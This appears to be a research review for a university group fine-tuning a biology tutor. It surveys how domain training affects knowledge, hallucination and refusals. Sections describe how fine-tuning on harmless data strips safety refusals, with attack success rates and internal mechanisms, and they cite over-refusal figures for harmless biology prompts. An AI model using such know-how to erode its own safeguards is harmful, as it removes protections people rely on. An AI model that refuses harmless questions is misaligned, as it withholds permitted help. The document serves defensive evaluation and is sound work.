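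The Llama result is a better reason for caution. Its average rose by 1.4 points while its scores on all three medical tests fell, with MedQA dropping from 67.01% to 60.49%. A 23-point gain on SciBench, a set of calculation problems, more than offset these losses in the average. The comparison cannot show whether MegaScience damaged Llama's medical knowledge or Meta's own chat training had improved it. Either way, someone reading only the average would have picked the model that did worse on the medical tests.

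Question format also affects these numbers. Nemotron-Science consists entirely of multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.28% on MedQA when trained on Nemotron-Science and 55.85% when trained on TextbookReasoning. On SciBench, it scored 23.44% with Nemotron-Science and 44.06% with TextbookReasoning. Fan and colleagues attribute the medical advantage to Nemotron-Science sharing MedQA's format. MegaScience raises the MedQA score by 6.7 points, compared with 1.6 for textbooks alone, but some of that gain is probably exam practice, because MegaScience includes 173,300 of the Nemotron-Science questions.

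### Training on the pages themselves

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), a group with overlapping membership, studied the other approach in *Data Darwinism Part I*. To find out what scientific text adds to a model that has never seen any, they trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters from scratch on web text, code and mathematics, with science removed. They then continued pretraining for 600 billion tokens, giving one version of each model more of the same general mixture and other versions a mixture that was half scientific books and papers.

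Qin and colleagues found that raw scientific text, scanned and filtered but otherwise unedited, gave almost no improvement over the general mixture, even on questions they had generated from scientific books and papers held out of training. Removing reference lists, page headers and scanning errors brought a gain of 0.38 points. The gain reached 1.36 points when a language model also rewrote the papers to spell out missing steps, define terms and add analogies. Qin and colleagues argue that researchers write papers for other experts and leave out reasoning that a model needs. They cleaned the books but did not rewrite them, partly because papers are denser and rewriting is costly.

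The rewriting model, Qwen3-235B, is far larger than the models being trained, so part of the gain may come from knowledge it added to the text. Using a weaker rewriter lowered the score by 0.52 points, which is consistent with this, although a weaker model might also explain the material less clearly.

With the fully processed corpus, the smaller model gained 2.12 points and the larger one 2.95 across more than 20 benchmarks. On the team's own science questions, they gained 5.60 and 8.40 points. A mix of half scientific and half general text worked best in the team's trials. That mix is a useful starting point for the university group, although a few thousand textbook pages come to perhaps two million tokens, hundreds of thousands of times fewer than 600 billion tokens.

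Neither team trained one model on textbook pages and another on questions from the same pages, so their results can't show which works better. A model trained on raw pages has to predict every definition and step of an argument, and may see the same fact in several wordings, but it gets no practice at answering a student. Question-and-answer pairs provide that practice and show how long an answer should be and how confident it should sound, but each fact may appear only once.

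*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) draws on earlier work to argue that supervised fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts, because a model needs to see a new fact many times and fine-tuning sets are comparatively small. It describes two methods as better suited: continued pretraining and retrieval, in which a program looks up a relevant passage and gives it to the model with the question. For a course with a fixed reading list, retrieval may be the simplest way to supply facts the model has never learned.

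### New facts or better recall

Suppose a chat model's score on a biology exam rises from 60% to 68% after training. The model may have learned new facts or become better at producing facts it already had. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to find out what the model knew before training.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, used a method called SLiCK, which asks the model each question several times with different worked examples in the prompt. A fact counts as highly known if the model always answers correctly and as unknown if it never does. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 Wikipedia facts of each kind and tested it on other highly known facts left out of the training set.

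The model first learned how to answer. Within one or two passes through the data, it got nearly all the known training questions right and 93% of the held-out ones. Then it began to learn the unknown facts, and its accuracy on the held-out questions fell to 78%. By the end it could answer 94.6% of the questions that had been new to it. When Kaplan and colleagues repeated the run with only known facts, accuracy on the held-out questions finished at 95.8%, so the drop came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

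The university group can adapt this design. Before training, it sorts the facts in its textbooks into those the model already gets right and those it doesn't, then removes every mention of half the unknown facts from the training material. Suppose there are 400 unknown facts, and the trained tutor gets 120 of the 200 included facts right (60%) and 30 of the 200 withheld ones (15%). The textbooks did not supply the withheld facts, so the 15% must reflect better recall, luck or skill at taking tests. Subtracting it from the 60% leaves 45 percentage points as an estimate of new knowledge. A third set, of known facts kept out of training, would show whether the tutor now gets wrong what it used to get right.

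### Forgetting and confident errors

New facts seem to make a small model forget old ones by interfering with facts it represents in a similar way, rather than by using up its capacity. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with invented facts. When they trained a model on the claim that "Bergadena", a made-up name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. These errors increased sharply as the team added more invented names. When the team used random codes as names instead, a million new facts caused almost no forgetting.

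If that carries over, biology could be a hard case because it has many families of similar names, such as the herpesviruses and the interleukins. A tutor that learns a new fact about one herpesvirus might start to get facts about another, such as Epstein–Barr, wrong. This is still a guess for biology, since the experiments used general knowledge and models of at most 8 billion parameters. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work which found that errors increase with the share of new knowledge in the fine-tuning data, and that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

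These errors also tend to sound confident. Becker and colleagues argue that if a training answer contains facts the model doesn't know, the model learns to write fluent claims that its knowledge doesn't support. To test removing such facts, they split the answers in 3,468 general chat examples into separate claims. They asked Qwen3-4B-Base five questions about each factual claim and collected two answers to each question. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims met this test, and another model rewrote the training answers to leave out those that didn't.

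When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model with ordinary fine-tuning made claims that were accurate 36.0% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the model fine-tuned after the trimming. But the second model declined to write 252 of the biographies, while the first declined 4, and it made only 2,561 accurate claims, compared with 5,061. Much of the improvement came from declining to write about obscure people. Students may well prefer a tutor that says when it doesn't know, but the university group should count those replies separately from safety refusals.

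Trimming unknown facts out of a textbook would defeat the purpose of using it. Kaplan and colleagues offer a way to keep them, called self-distillation. They first train the model briefly on known facts and freeze a copy. The model then continues training on everything, with a penalty for drifting away from the frozen copy:

total loss = L(task) + λ × L(distill)

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the training answers. The second measures how far its next-token probabilities differ from the frozen copy's, and λ, set to 1, is the weight of that penalty. With the penalty, accuracy on the held-out facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without it. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the drop was 1.7 points, compared with 7.4 for ordinary fine-tuning.

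A group that wants a model to explain better, and doesn't need it to memorise new facts, can also train only the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another, and freeze the rest. When Kaplan and colleagues did this, the model learned the answer format and kept 93.1% accuracy on the held-out facts, but learned only 1% of the new ones.

### When false biology raises the score

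O'Brien and colleagues trained some of their filtered models on deliberately false biology, hoping to suppress hazardous knowledge further. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology forget set in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other altered the papers radically, with constant references to high-school cell biology. The team then mixed these documents into the annealing data.

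The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the WMDP-Bio tests. O'Brien and colleagues had not expected this, since false information should not help a model answer correctly. They suspect, but did not test, that biology-themed text made the models more responsive to biology concepts and so better at exploiting cues in the questions. The rewriting may also have left some true statements in place, particularly in the subtler version. The proxy scores did not change when the team fine-tuned filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

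The result means that a higher biology score after training on textbooks is not enough to show that a model has learned more biology. If false documents can raise a score, true ones could raise it partly in the same way. Comparing the gains on different questions can help show what the model learned. One filtered model got 49% of the 405 guessable WMDP-Bio questions right and 35% of the other 868. If domain training mostly raises the score on the guessable questions, and the gain disappears when the answer options are hidden, the model has probably become better at taking the test. Newly learned facts should help with both groups of questions, even without the answer options.

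Whether harmless textbooks raise proxy-hazard scores is important to a group that intends to share its tutor, but none of the three teams measured this. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues included WMDP-Bio among their benchmarks. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio throughout but did not fine-tune on ordinary biology textbooks. Some increase would be unsurprising, since the proxy questions include some ordinary coursework.

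The university group could run the missing test on a small scale. It would train one copy of its chat model on the full set of textbooks and another on the same amount of text on plant physiology and ecology, with questions in the same format. If both copies improve equally on WMDP-Bio, the virology chapters are not the cause. If only the first copy improves, the group can check which questions it now gets right and whether the textbooks contain the answers.

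## How fine-tuning on harmless domain text changes refusals

Research since 2023 gives the university group reason to check whether training on biology textbooks changes what its tutor refuses, even though the textbooks contain no harmful requests or refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a summary by members of the same team, reports that ten openly harmful examples overrode many of the safeguards in both models. Popular datasets with no harmful content also made the models answer more harmful requests, though the effect was smaller.

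Those harmless datasets were general collections of instructions and answers, such as Alpaca. To judge whether textbooks could have a similar effect, the group needs to know why harmless examples affect refusals.

### What the training objective leaves open

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to minimise a loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

Each fine-tuning example pairs a question with an answer, and the loss falls as the model gives those answers a higher probability. None of the examples contains a hazardous request, so a model that refuses such requests can have the same loss as one that answers them.

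The model uses the same parameters for h as for the textbook questions, so training on one can change its response to the other. A small training step with learning rate η changes the log-probability of a refusal, r, by approximately:

Δ log P(r | h) ≈ η × (g · s)

Here g is the direction in parameter space that most increases the probability of the training answers, and s is the direction that most increases the probability of the refusal. Training makes refusals more likely if the dot product of g and s is positive and less likely if it is negative. A negative product is plausible with question-and-answer data, because every example trains the model to give an immediate, helpful answer and none trains it to decline.

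Several research groups have blamed weakened refusals on a small number of outlier training examples that conflict most strongly with refusing. If they were right, a developer could protect the model by removing those examples. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Routing Breaks* by training Llama 3.1 8B on 100 examples from Alpaca, then measuring the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe reply. Researchers call this share the attack success rate, although here the model was only fine-tuned on harmless data.

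The rate was 6.2% before training and 76.2% after training on random examples. Training on the 100 examples with the least conflict raised the rate to 52.7%, and a second way of ranking the examples gave 66.7%. In a version of the model that had received 10,000 extra refusal examples, the second method's low-conflict examples weakened refusals more than random ones did (70.6%, compared with 63.4%). Careful selection may reduce the loss of refusals, but the university group has little reason to rely on it given these results.

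### The routing account

Guo and colleagues propose that refusal training mostly affects how a model uses what it has already learned. During pretraining, a model learns to represent harmful content along with everything else. Refusal training then connects those representations to a refusal at the output, which the team calls routing. In their account, fine-tuning on harmless text disrupts this connection but leaves the representations largely intact.

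The team fine-tuned two chat models on 100 and on 5,000 Alpaca examples. They updated all the parameters in some runs and used LoRA in others, which uses less compute because it keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

| Model and method | Unsafe replies: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
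|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all parameters | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all parameters | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples takes only 25 updates, with five passes through the data and 20 examples in each batch. Guo and colleagues describe the accompanying loss of general ability as comparatively limited. That is fair for Qwen, which kept 91% of its MMLU knowledge after correction for chance. Llama kept 69% after 100 examples and only 7% after 5,000, which left it close to guessing. The longer training damaged far more than Llama's refusals and would make it a poor tutor.

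The Llama LoRA run is more worrying for a group with a modest budget. After 5,000 examples, unsafe replies rose to 44.8%, while the MMLU score fell by only about three points. A developer who tested only the model's knowledge would probably have been satisfied with it. The same method barely affected Qwen, so a result from one base model may not apply to another.

To locate the change inside the model, Guo and colleagues used the Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive a chosen output is to changes in the parameters. They calculated it separately for each block of parameters:

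F = (1/N) × Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

In this formula, gᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal to harmful prompt i. For any unit vector v, vᵀFv is the average of (gᵢ · v)², so it measures how steeply the log-probability changes when the parameters move along v. The largest eigenvalue of F, which the team calls sharpness, is the value of vᵀFv in the steepest direction.

In the baseline model, refusals depended more heavily on a few directions than answers to science questions did. The steepest directions accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. After a model with extra refusal training was fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness in part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions.

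This evidence does not establish what caused the loss of refusals. The gradient of a log-probability tends to be small when a model is almost certain to refuse and larger when a refusal becomes less likely. Losing refusals could therefore increase sharpness, whatever caused the loss. This explains the concentration in the final layer less well, because sharpness in the middle layers continued to fall. However, the measurements come after the damage, so they can't show which change happened first.

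The team also converted the model's activity at each layer into scores for possible next words, a technique called the logit lens. After fine-tuning, the scores for words that begin a refusal still rose through the later layers, but the scores for words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and finished higher. The model still had a tendency to refuse, but its tendency to comply was now stronger.

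In another experiment, Guo and colleagues copied activity from the model that refused into the fine-tuned one, a technique called activation patching. Copying the final layer's activity restored 96.9% of the original gap between refusal and compliance scores, which is unsurprising because that activity almost directly determines the next word. The more useful result is that copying activity at earlier layers restored less, which suggests that later parts of the fine-tuned model overrode the copied activity.

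After training on 100 harmless examples, training on ten refusal examples brought unsafe replies back to 0%. Starting each reply with words such as "I'm sorry" also reduced unsafe replies, from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model trained on 10,000 extra refusal examples and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one trained on 256. The team argues that the opening words add no knowledge of what is harmful, so the model must have kept that knowledge. A stricter test would check whether the model still answers harmless questions after the same opening words, since a model that refuses after any apology would also give fewer unsafe replies.

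Each reported behavioural result is an average over two training runs with different random seeds, and the models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The loss of refusals is large enough that it is probably not noise. The proposed mechanism is less certain, though the quick recovery of refusals is good evidence that fine-tuning had not erased what they depend on.

### Forgetting, and the effect of unfamiliar text

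*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. In its experiments, Llama 2 and Mistral gave more unsafe replies after fine-tuning on school mathematics, sentiment classification or code. Forgetting and disrupted routing are compatible explanations, because a model could forget when to refuse while still representing the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Guo and colleagues themselves suggest that forgetting plays a larger part in long training runs.

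The text itself seems to make a difference. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.2 1B write its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and in Dolly, a similar dataset. Training the model on those answers produced far fewer harmful replies than training it on the datasets' original answers. Most of the change therefore came from something in the content or style of the unfamiliar original answers, rather than from the fine-tuning procedure.

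Fraser and colleagues describe their models as instruction-tuned, but the versions they link to have the names of the plain pretrained models. If they used those versions, some of the increase in harmful replies could come from models learning to follow instructions of any kind.

Textbook answers could be unfamiliar to the model in both content and style. The university group could have its own chat model rewrite them in a more familiar style while keeping the facts, which might disturb refusals less. Nobody appears to have tested this with biology. Format may also matter for biology study guides, which are full of lists. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work that found examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most damage.

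Continued pretraining on raw textbook pages could affect refusals less than question-and-answer training does, because the model doesn't practise answering requests. It could also affect them more, because the text is so unlike a conversation. The experiments by Guo and by Fraser used instructions paired with answers, so we can't tell from them which is true.

### What happened to medical models

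Medicine is the closest field to biology in which researchers have compared specialist models with their general counterparts. In 2024, Han and colleagues published MedSafetyBench, a set of harmful medical requests based on the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. According to Paramkusham's *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026), its main finding was that publicly available medical models often failed to meet standards based on those principles. This finding does not establish that medical training caused the failures.

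*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) used the same ethical principles to compare 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful instructions. It could refuse or choose from 11 robot skills, such as moving somewhere or picking something up. A judge model, GPT-5.4, decided whether each response violated any of the principles.

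On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower than that of their counterparts, or about nine of the 270 instructions. Only seven of the 14 medical models improved, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.451). The UltraMedical models had lower violation rates than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models had higher ones. MedGemma did better than its counterpart at 27 billion parameters but worse at 4 billion.

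These results show that medical expertise doesn't reliably make a model safer. Medical training may still have an effect, since opposite effects could cancel out and 14 pairs are too few to detect a modest average change. The developers used different data and methods, so the comparison can't show which part of UltraMedical's training helped.

Many of the models rarely refused harmful requests even before fine-tuning, so they had few refusals to lose. The Llama family, which includes most of the medical models, had an average violation rate of 80.7%. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that robot control itself may weaken refusals, because the model has to produce structured commands and safety training transfers poorly to that format. Fine-tuning could remove many more refusals from a biology tutor that starts out refusing reliably.

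Harm can also be easier to recognise in robot instructions than in biology questions. Anyone can see what is wrong with the instructions to ignore an emergency alarm or give a patient someone else's medication. A biology request may use the vocabulary of ordinary research, and the model may need considerable expertise to tell whether it is hazardous. Training on textbooks could improve that judgement even while it weakens the tendency to refuse.

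Most model families had higher violation rates on instructions that look like normal clinical work, such as those about medical devices and delayed emergency care, than on instructions involving obvious theft or destruction. If the same pattern holds in biology, blunt requests for something dangerous would be a poor test of whether a tutor still refuses less obvious dangerous requests.

Text conversations are a closer match than robot commands, and the available comparisons in text are less favourable to medical training. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested models in multi-turn Japanese conversations, where higher scores mean safer responses. Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 and its medical version, II-Medical-8B, scored 4.50. For the 32-billion-parameter versions, the scores were 6.40 and 4.85. The drop was greater for the larger model, the opposite of what happened with MedGemma, so model size alone does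 not reliably predict how medical training affects safety.

A medical model can also keep refusing plainly worded harmful requests. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set out to repair refusals after domain training. Before the repair, one of their starting models, a medical version of Llama 2, gave no unsafe replies to 100 such requests, but its unsafe reply rate was 18.4% under one harsher form of testing. A perfect score on simple requests is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse harmful requests in other tests.

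Paramkusham's experiments control the training better because he applied the same procedure to several models. He fine-tuned three small chat models on medical, legal and financial data, using LoRA and three seeds. The medical set contained 9,502 exam and research questions. For the two models with safety training, the share of general harmful requests they did not refuse rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points across the three fields. The largest increase was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 2B after medical training. Guo and colleagues found much larger changes with full fine-tuning.

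The medical results suggest that the tutor could realistically refuse less often after fine-tuning, though this isn't certain. The size of the drop depends on the model, the data and the training method, and a modest drop is easy to confuse with ordinary variation between runs.

### Variation between runs

Fraser and colleagues measured that variation with 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model. They trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, each on 14,624 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, and repeated every run with five seeds. The 150 checkpoints also include those from the runs on Llama's own answers. They saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, or complete passes through the data.

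They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and used an automatic judge to measure the share that the model fulfilled. Results varied most for Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs, which fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests across runs that differed only in their random seed.

Training for more epochs either increased the harmfulness score or left it at its already raised level. In earlier studies, Qi and colleagues reported a small decrease in harmfulness between one and five epochs, but another team reported a general increase. The university group should therefore save and test several checkpoints, since the one with the best biology score may not be the best at refusing harmful requests.

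Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, had an inconsistent effect. Llama's average score was higher at 0.7 than at zero, while Mistral's showed no clear difference. The same checkpoint gave different scores when the team tested it repeatedly at 0.7, and the fine-tuned models generally varied more than the originals. The tutor's refusals should therefore be tested at the settings students will use, with several replies to each prompt.

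A scoring error can be larger than any of these effects. Paramkusham's keyword program initially missed refusals that contained a curly apostrophe in words such as "can't". This inflated Llama 3.2 1B's attack success rate several-fold, which looked like a safety collapse. The apparent collapse disappeared when he made the program treat both kinds of apostrophe alike. Reading a few dozen replies would probably have revealed the mistake.

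Fine-tuning through a company's service can give different results. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's interface, the resulting model scored lower on harmfulness than the original. They suspect that OpenAI applies its own safety measures during or after training. A group that downloads an open-weight model has to provide those measures itself.

### How many runs the group needs

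The university group can use the variation between Fraser and colleagues' runs to plan its own experiment. They report the range of scores, not the standard deviation, but one gives a rough estimate of the other. If five scores come from a normal distribution, the gap between the highest and lowest averages 2.33 standard deviations. For the most extreme case, the standard deviation is therefore about:

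σ ≈ (0.82 − 0.73) / 2.33 ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points

Suppose the group wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size Δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If it has measured the original model precisely, the number of fine-tuning runs it needs is approximately:

n ≈ 7.84 × (σ/Δ)² + 2

The factor 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the chosen error rates. The 2 is added because the group has to estimate σ from a small number of runs. Comparing two sets of training data, such as textbooks on virology and textbooks on plants, takes about 2 × 7.84 × (σ/Δ)² + 1 runs for each set, because the results of both vary.

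| Change in refusal rate to detect | Runs to compare with the original model | Runs per group to compare two training sets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 4 | 4 |
| 5 percentage points | 7 | 11 |
| 3 percentage points | 16 | 28 |

Five fine-tuning runs are a sensible start. If the standard deviation between runs is 3.9 points, their average would have to differ from the original model's score by about 4.8 points for a 95% confidence interval to exclude zero. A jump from 6% to 75% unsafe replies would be clear from fewer runs. Establishing an average change of 3 points, close to what Paramkusham found, would take more.

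These numbers are deliberately cautious because they use the largest spread that Fraser and colleagues highlight. They are also rough, because five scores give an imprecise estimate of a standard deviation and the group's tutor may vary more or less than a 1-billion-parameter model trained on general instructions. After its first five runs, the group should recalculate using the standard deviation of its own results instead of 3.9.

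More runs can't make up for too few prompts. If a test has only 40 hazardous requests, a five-point drop in the refusal rate means the model answered two more of them, and another set of 40 might give a different result. The test should include enough prompts to cover several biology topics.

The group needs to repeat the training only if it wants to claim that fine-tuning on textbooks tends to change refusals. Students will use only one tutor, and the group can measure that model's refusals without training any others. Even if five runs show no change on average, the model chosen for release might have lost more refusals than the rest.

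### The missing biology experiment

No published study appears to have compared a chat model's refusals of biology requests before and after training it on biology textbooks. The closest results are in *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on 500 hazardous biology prompts. Replies violated the benchmark's policy 90.2% of the time for BioMistral, a biomedical model, and 67.4% of the time for Med-LLaMA3, a medical model.

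Jiang and colleagues suggest that further training on domain text weakened BioMistral's safeguards. They may be right, but their results don't include the general models that the specialist models were built from, so they can't show whether the safeguards changed. Some general models also had high violation rates, including Grok-3 at 89.4% and DeepSeek-V3 at 85.6%. The team also favoured prompts that drew harmful replies from three small open models, which makes high violation rates more likely for other small open models.

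Fine-tuning on harmless biology text may affect refusals differently from fine-tuning on medical text, because models sometimes refuse even harmless biology questions. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) examined internal features associated with refusals in one model family. One feature was active on 82 of 100 harmless biology prompts, even though the model answered them. The paper suggests that this feature may detect biology in general rather than hazard. This interpretation is tentative because the researchers chose the features statistically and did not confirm what each one represents.

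If that interpretation is correct, textbook training could have a particularly direct effect on biology refusals. Every harmless question and answer would teach the model to discuss biology, and might also make it less likely to refuse hazardous requests. Some reduction in refusals could be welcome. In the same paper's tests, Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 83% of harmless biology prompts and 95% of prompts close to hazardous topics. A model like that should refuse less often, provided the reduction comes mainly from harmless questions.

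Refusals in high-risk areas and over-refusals across biology don't have to fall together. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models and concluded that stronger refusals in high-risk areas need not increase over-refusal in biology more widely. But they compared finished models, so their results can't show how one model's refusals would change during textbook training.

A direct test could reuse the comparison suggested earlier for WMDP-Bio, in which some copies of a chat model are trained on a full set of biology textbooks and others on plant physiology and ecology. Researchers would compare the two groups' refusal rates and selectivity on hazardous prompts, harmless prompts about viruses and ordinary student questions. Detecting a five-point difference would require about 11 copies per group if the runs varied as much as in Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case.

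A larger drop in refusals after training on the full set would suggest that the additional biology, such as the virology chapters, was responsible rather than fine-tuning in general. Repeating the experiment with raw pages would also show whether continued pretraining preserves refusals better than training on questions and answers. Until someone runs such a test, the university group can use the medical results to decide what to look for, but not to predict how much its tutor's refusals will drop.

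## Keeping and restoring refusals during domain training

The university group can protect its tutor's refusals while preparing the textbook questions or training the model, or restore them afterwards if tests show that the tutor now answers requests it used to refuse. Researchers have developed methods for each of these stages, but they tested them mainly on general instructions and on medical, legal and financial models, so the results are only indirect evidence about biology.

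### Dropping the examples that do the most damage

A toxicity filter would not flag a textbook question, even one that weakens refusals when used for training. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each training example by how far its answer is likely to push the model towards compliance.

They start with 100 harmful requests, each with one refusal and one answer that complies. They run both kinds of reply through the chat model and record its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each layer. Subtracting the average for refusals from the average for compliant answers gives a direction, v, that points from refusing towards complying. The team uses the layer where v separates the two kinds of reply most cleanly. The score of a training example is then:

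score = (h(training answer) − h(model's own answer)) · v

Here h is the average activity over an answer at the chosen layer. A high score means the training answer is more compliant than the one the model would have written. Generating the model's own answer to every question takes too much compute for a large dataset, so the team uses the activity at the last token of the question instead. They report a correlation above 0.9 between this shortcut and GPT-4's ratings of compliance, averaged over whole sets of replies. The test was easy because the replies included outright refusals, so it doesn't show that the score can rank two ordinary, harmless answers.

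The main experiment used LoRA to fine-tune chat models on 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, with and without the highest-scoring 20%. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe replies on three sets of harmful requests.

| Training data | DirectHarm4 | HarmBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 11.0% | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| Alpaca, all examples | 61.8% | 47.5% | 34.5% |
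| Alpaca, riskiest 20% removed | 32.5% | 14.5% | 10.3% |
| Dolly, all examples | 80.5% | 80.0% | 59.7% |
| Dolly, riskiest 20% removed | 47.0% | 37.5% | 17.9% |

Filtering prevented much of the damage, but the Dolly model still gave unsafe replies far more often than the original. The smaller training set doesn't explain the improvement, since a competing filter that also removed 20% of Alpaca only reduced the DirectHarm4 figure to 58.3%. The Dolly results for the other two models are less reliable because some rows are identical in both, which suggests a copying error.

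When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on only the 1,000 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples, it gave unsafe replies to 0.75% of DirectHarm4 requests, a lower rate than the original model's. This result is more encouraging than that of Guo and colleagues, who found that even low-conflict examples badly weakened refusals. The two teams scored examples differently. Guo and colleagues also appear to have updated all the model's parameters, so selection may work better with LoRA.

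The filter might remove some of the best teaching material for a tutor. It removes high-scoring examples, which in Dolly tended to have long answers to open-ended questions, while the low-scoring ones included classification tasks and questions about a supplied passage. A good explanation of how T cells recognise an infected cell is also long and open-ended. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues do not report how well the filtered models performed their tasks. The group should therefore check the examples the filter would remove before deleting them. Having the chat model rewrite those answers, as suggested earlier, should reduce their scores, because the score measures distance from the model's own answer.

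The method doesn't apply directly to continued pretraining, since a raw textbook page has no question to compare with an answer.

### Mixing in safety examples

The group can also add examples of how to handle harmful requests, so that the model learns to keep refusing them. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with only ten such examples, although they added these after the harmless examples.

In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on 12,000 worked solutions to reasoning problems, and another on the same solutions plus 1,300 safety examples, a ratio of about 90 to 10. They then measured how often each model handled harmful requests safely, which included giving partial answers that left out the harmful part as well as refusing. On the AdvBench benchmark, the first model handled 17% of the requests safely and the second handled all of them safely.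 On SORRY-Bench, the rate rose from 33% to 98%. The MMLU score hardly changed (66.6% and 66.7%).

The main training data made a large difference. When trained on Tulu-3, a general instruction set, the model handled every AdvBench request safely even without the extra examples. Textbook questions are more like the reasoning problems than like Tulu-3, because they too normally include no refusals.

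However, the team started from base models, which had no chat training and few refusals to lose. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to handle harmful requests from a small part of its fine-tuning data, but not how many examples a chat model needs to keep its existing refusals. The 90:10 ratio is therefore only a starting point for the university group.

### Holding the refusal signal steady

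Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, change the training procedure. They freeze the chat model and train small modules that edit its internal activity at chosen layers, turning h into h + Δ. Before training, they find a few directions in the original model's activity that are associated with refusing. The loss then has two parts:

total loss = L(task) + λ × average of ‖PΔ‖²

P is a projection that keeps only the part of an edit that lies along the refusal directions. The penalty applies only to that part, so the rest of the edit is unrestricted. A larger λ protects the refusal directions more strongly, and a λ of 0 removes the protection. This penalty resembles the one Kaplan and colleagues used to protect old facts, but it covers a few internal directions instead of the model's whole output.

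Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two harmless datasets, MedQA (medical exam questions) and OpenOrca (general instructions and answers). They then measured how often each model refused harmful requests from three benchmarks.

| Training data and method | Refused, AdvBench | Refused, DirectHarm4 | Refused, JailbreakBench | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, ordinary LoRA | 65.0% | 67.0% | 62.0% | 79.2% |
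| MedQA, RefusalGuard | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| OpenOrca, ordinary LoRA | 63.0% | 65.5% | 60.5% | 82.7% |
| OpenOrca, RefusalGuard | 95.2% | 94.5% | 95.0% | 80.4% |

RefusalGuard kept about 30 percentage points more refusals than ordinary LoRA on each benchmark, but its task accuracy was about two points lower. The results don't include the original model's task accuracy, so we can't tell what share of the gain from fine-tuning was lost. If MedQA training had added only four points, for example, losing 1.7 of them would erase more than 40% of the gain.

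Some of the improvement might come from freezing the model rather than from the penalty, but a separate test with different values of λ suggests that the penalty matters. Without it, the edited model gave unsafe replies to 41% of harmful requests and scored 78.1% on its task. With λ at 0.1, unsafe replies fell to 12% and the task score to 77.2%. At 0.5, unsafe replies fell to 7%, the same as before fine-tuning, but the task score dropped to 74.9%. Asif and Amiri do not identify the training data for this test.

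The results need independent confirmation. Asif and Amiri's reference for OpenOrca points to OpenRCA, an unrelated dataset about software failures, and they do not explain how they scored accuracy on open-ended instructions. They also give a single figure for each setting, with no measure of variation between runs. The loss of refusals after ordinary LoRA training on MedQA is much larger than the changes of up to 10.3 points that Paramkusham found with the same general method. Different learning rates or amounts of data could explain the difference. The university group's own losses may not be as large, and RefusalGuard may not recover as much.

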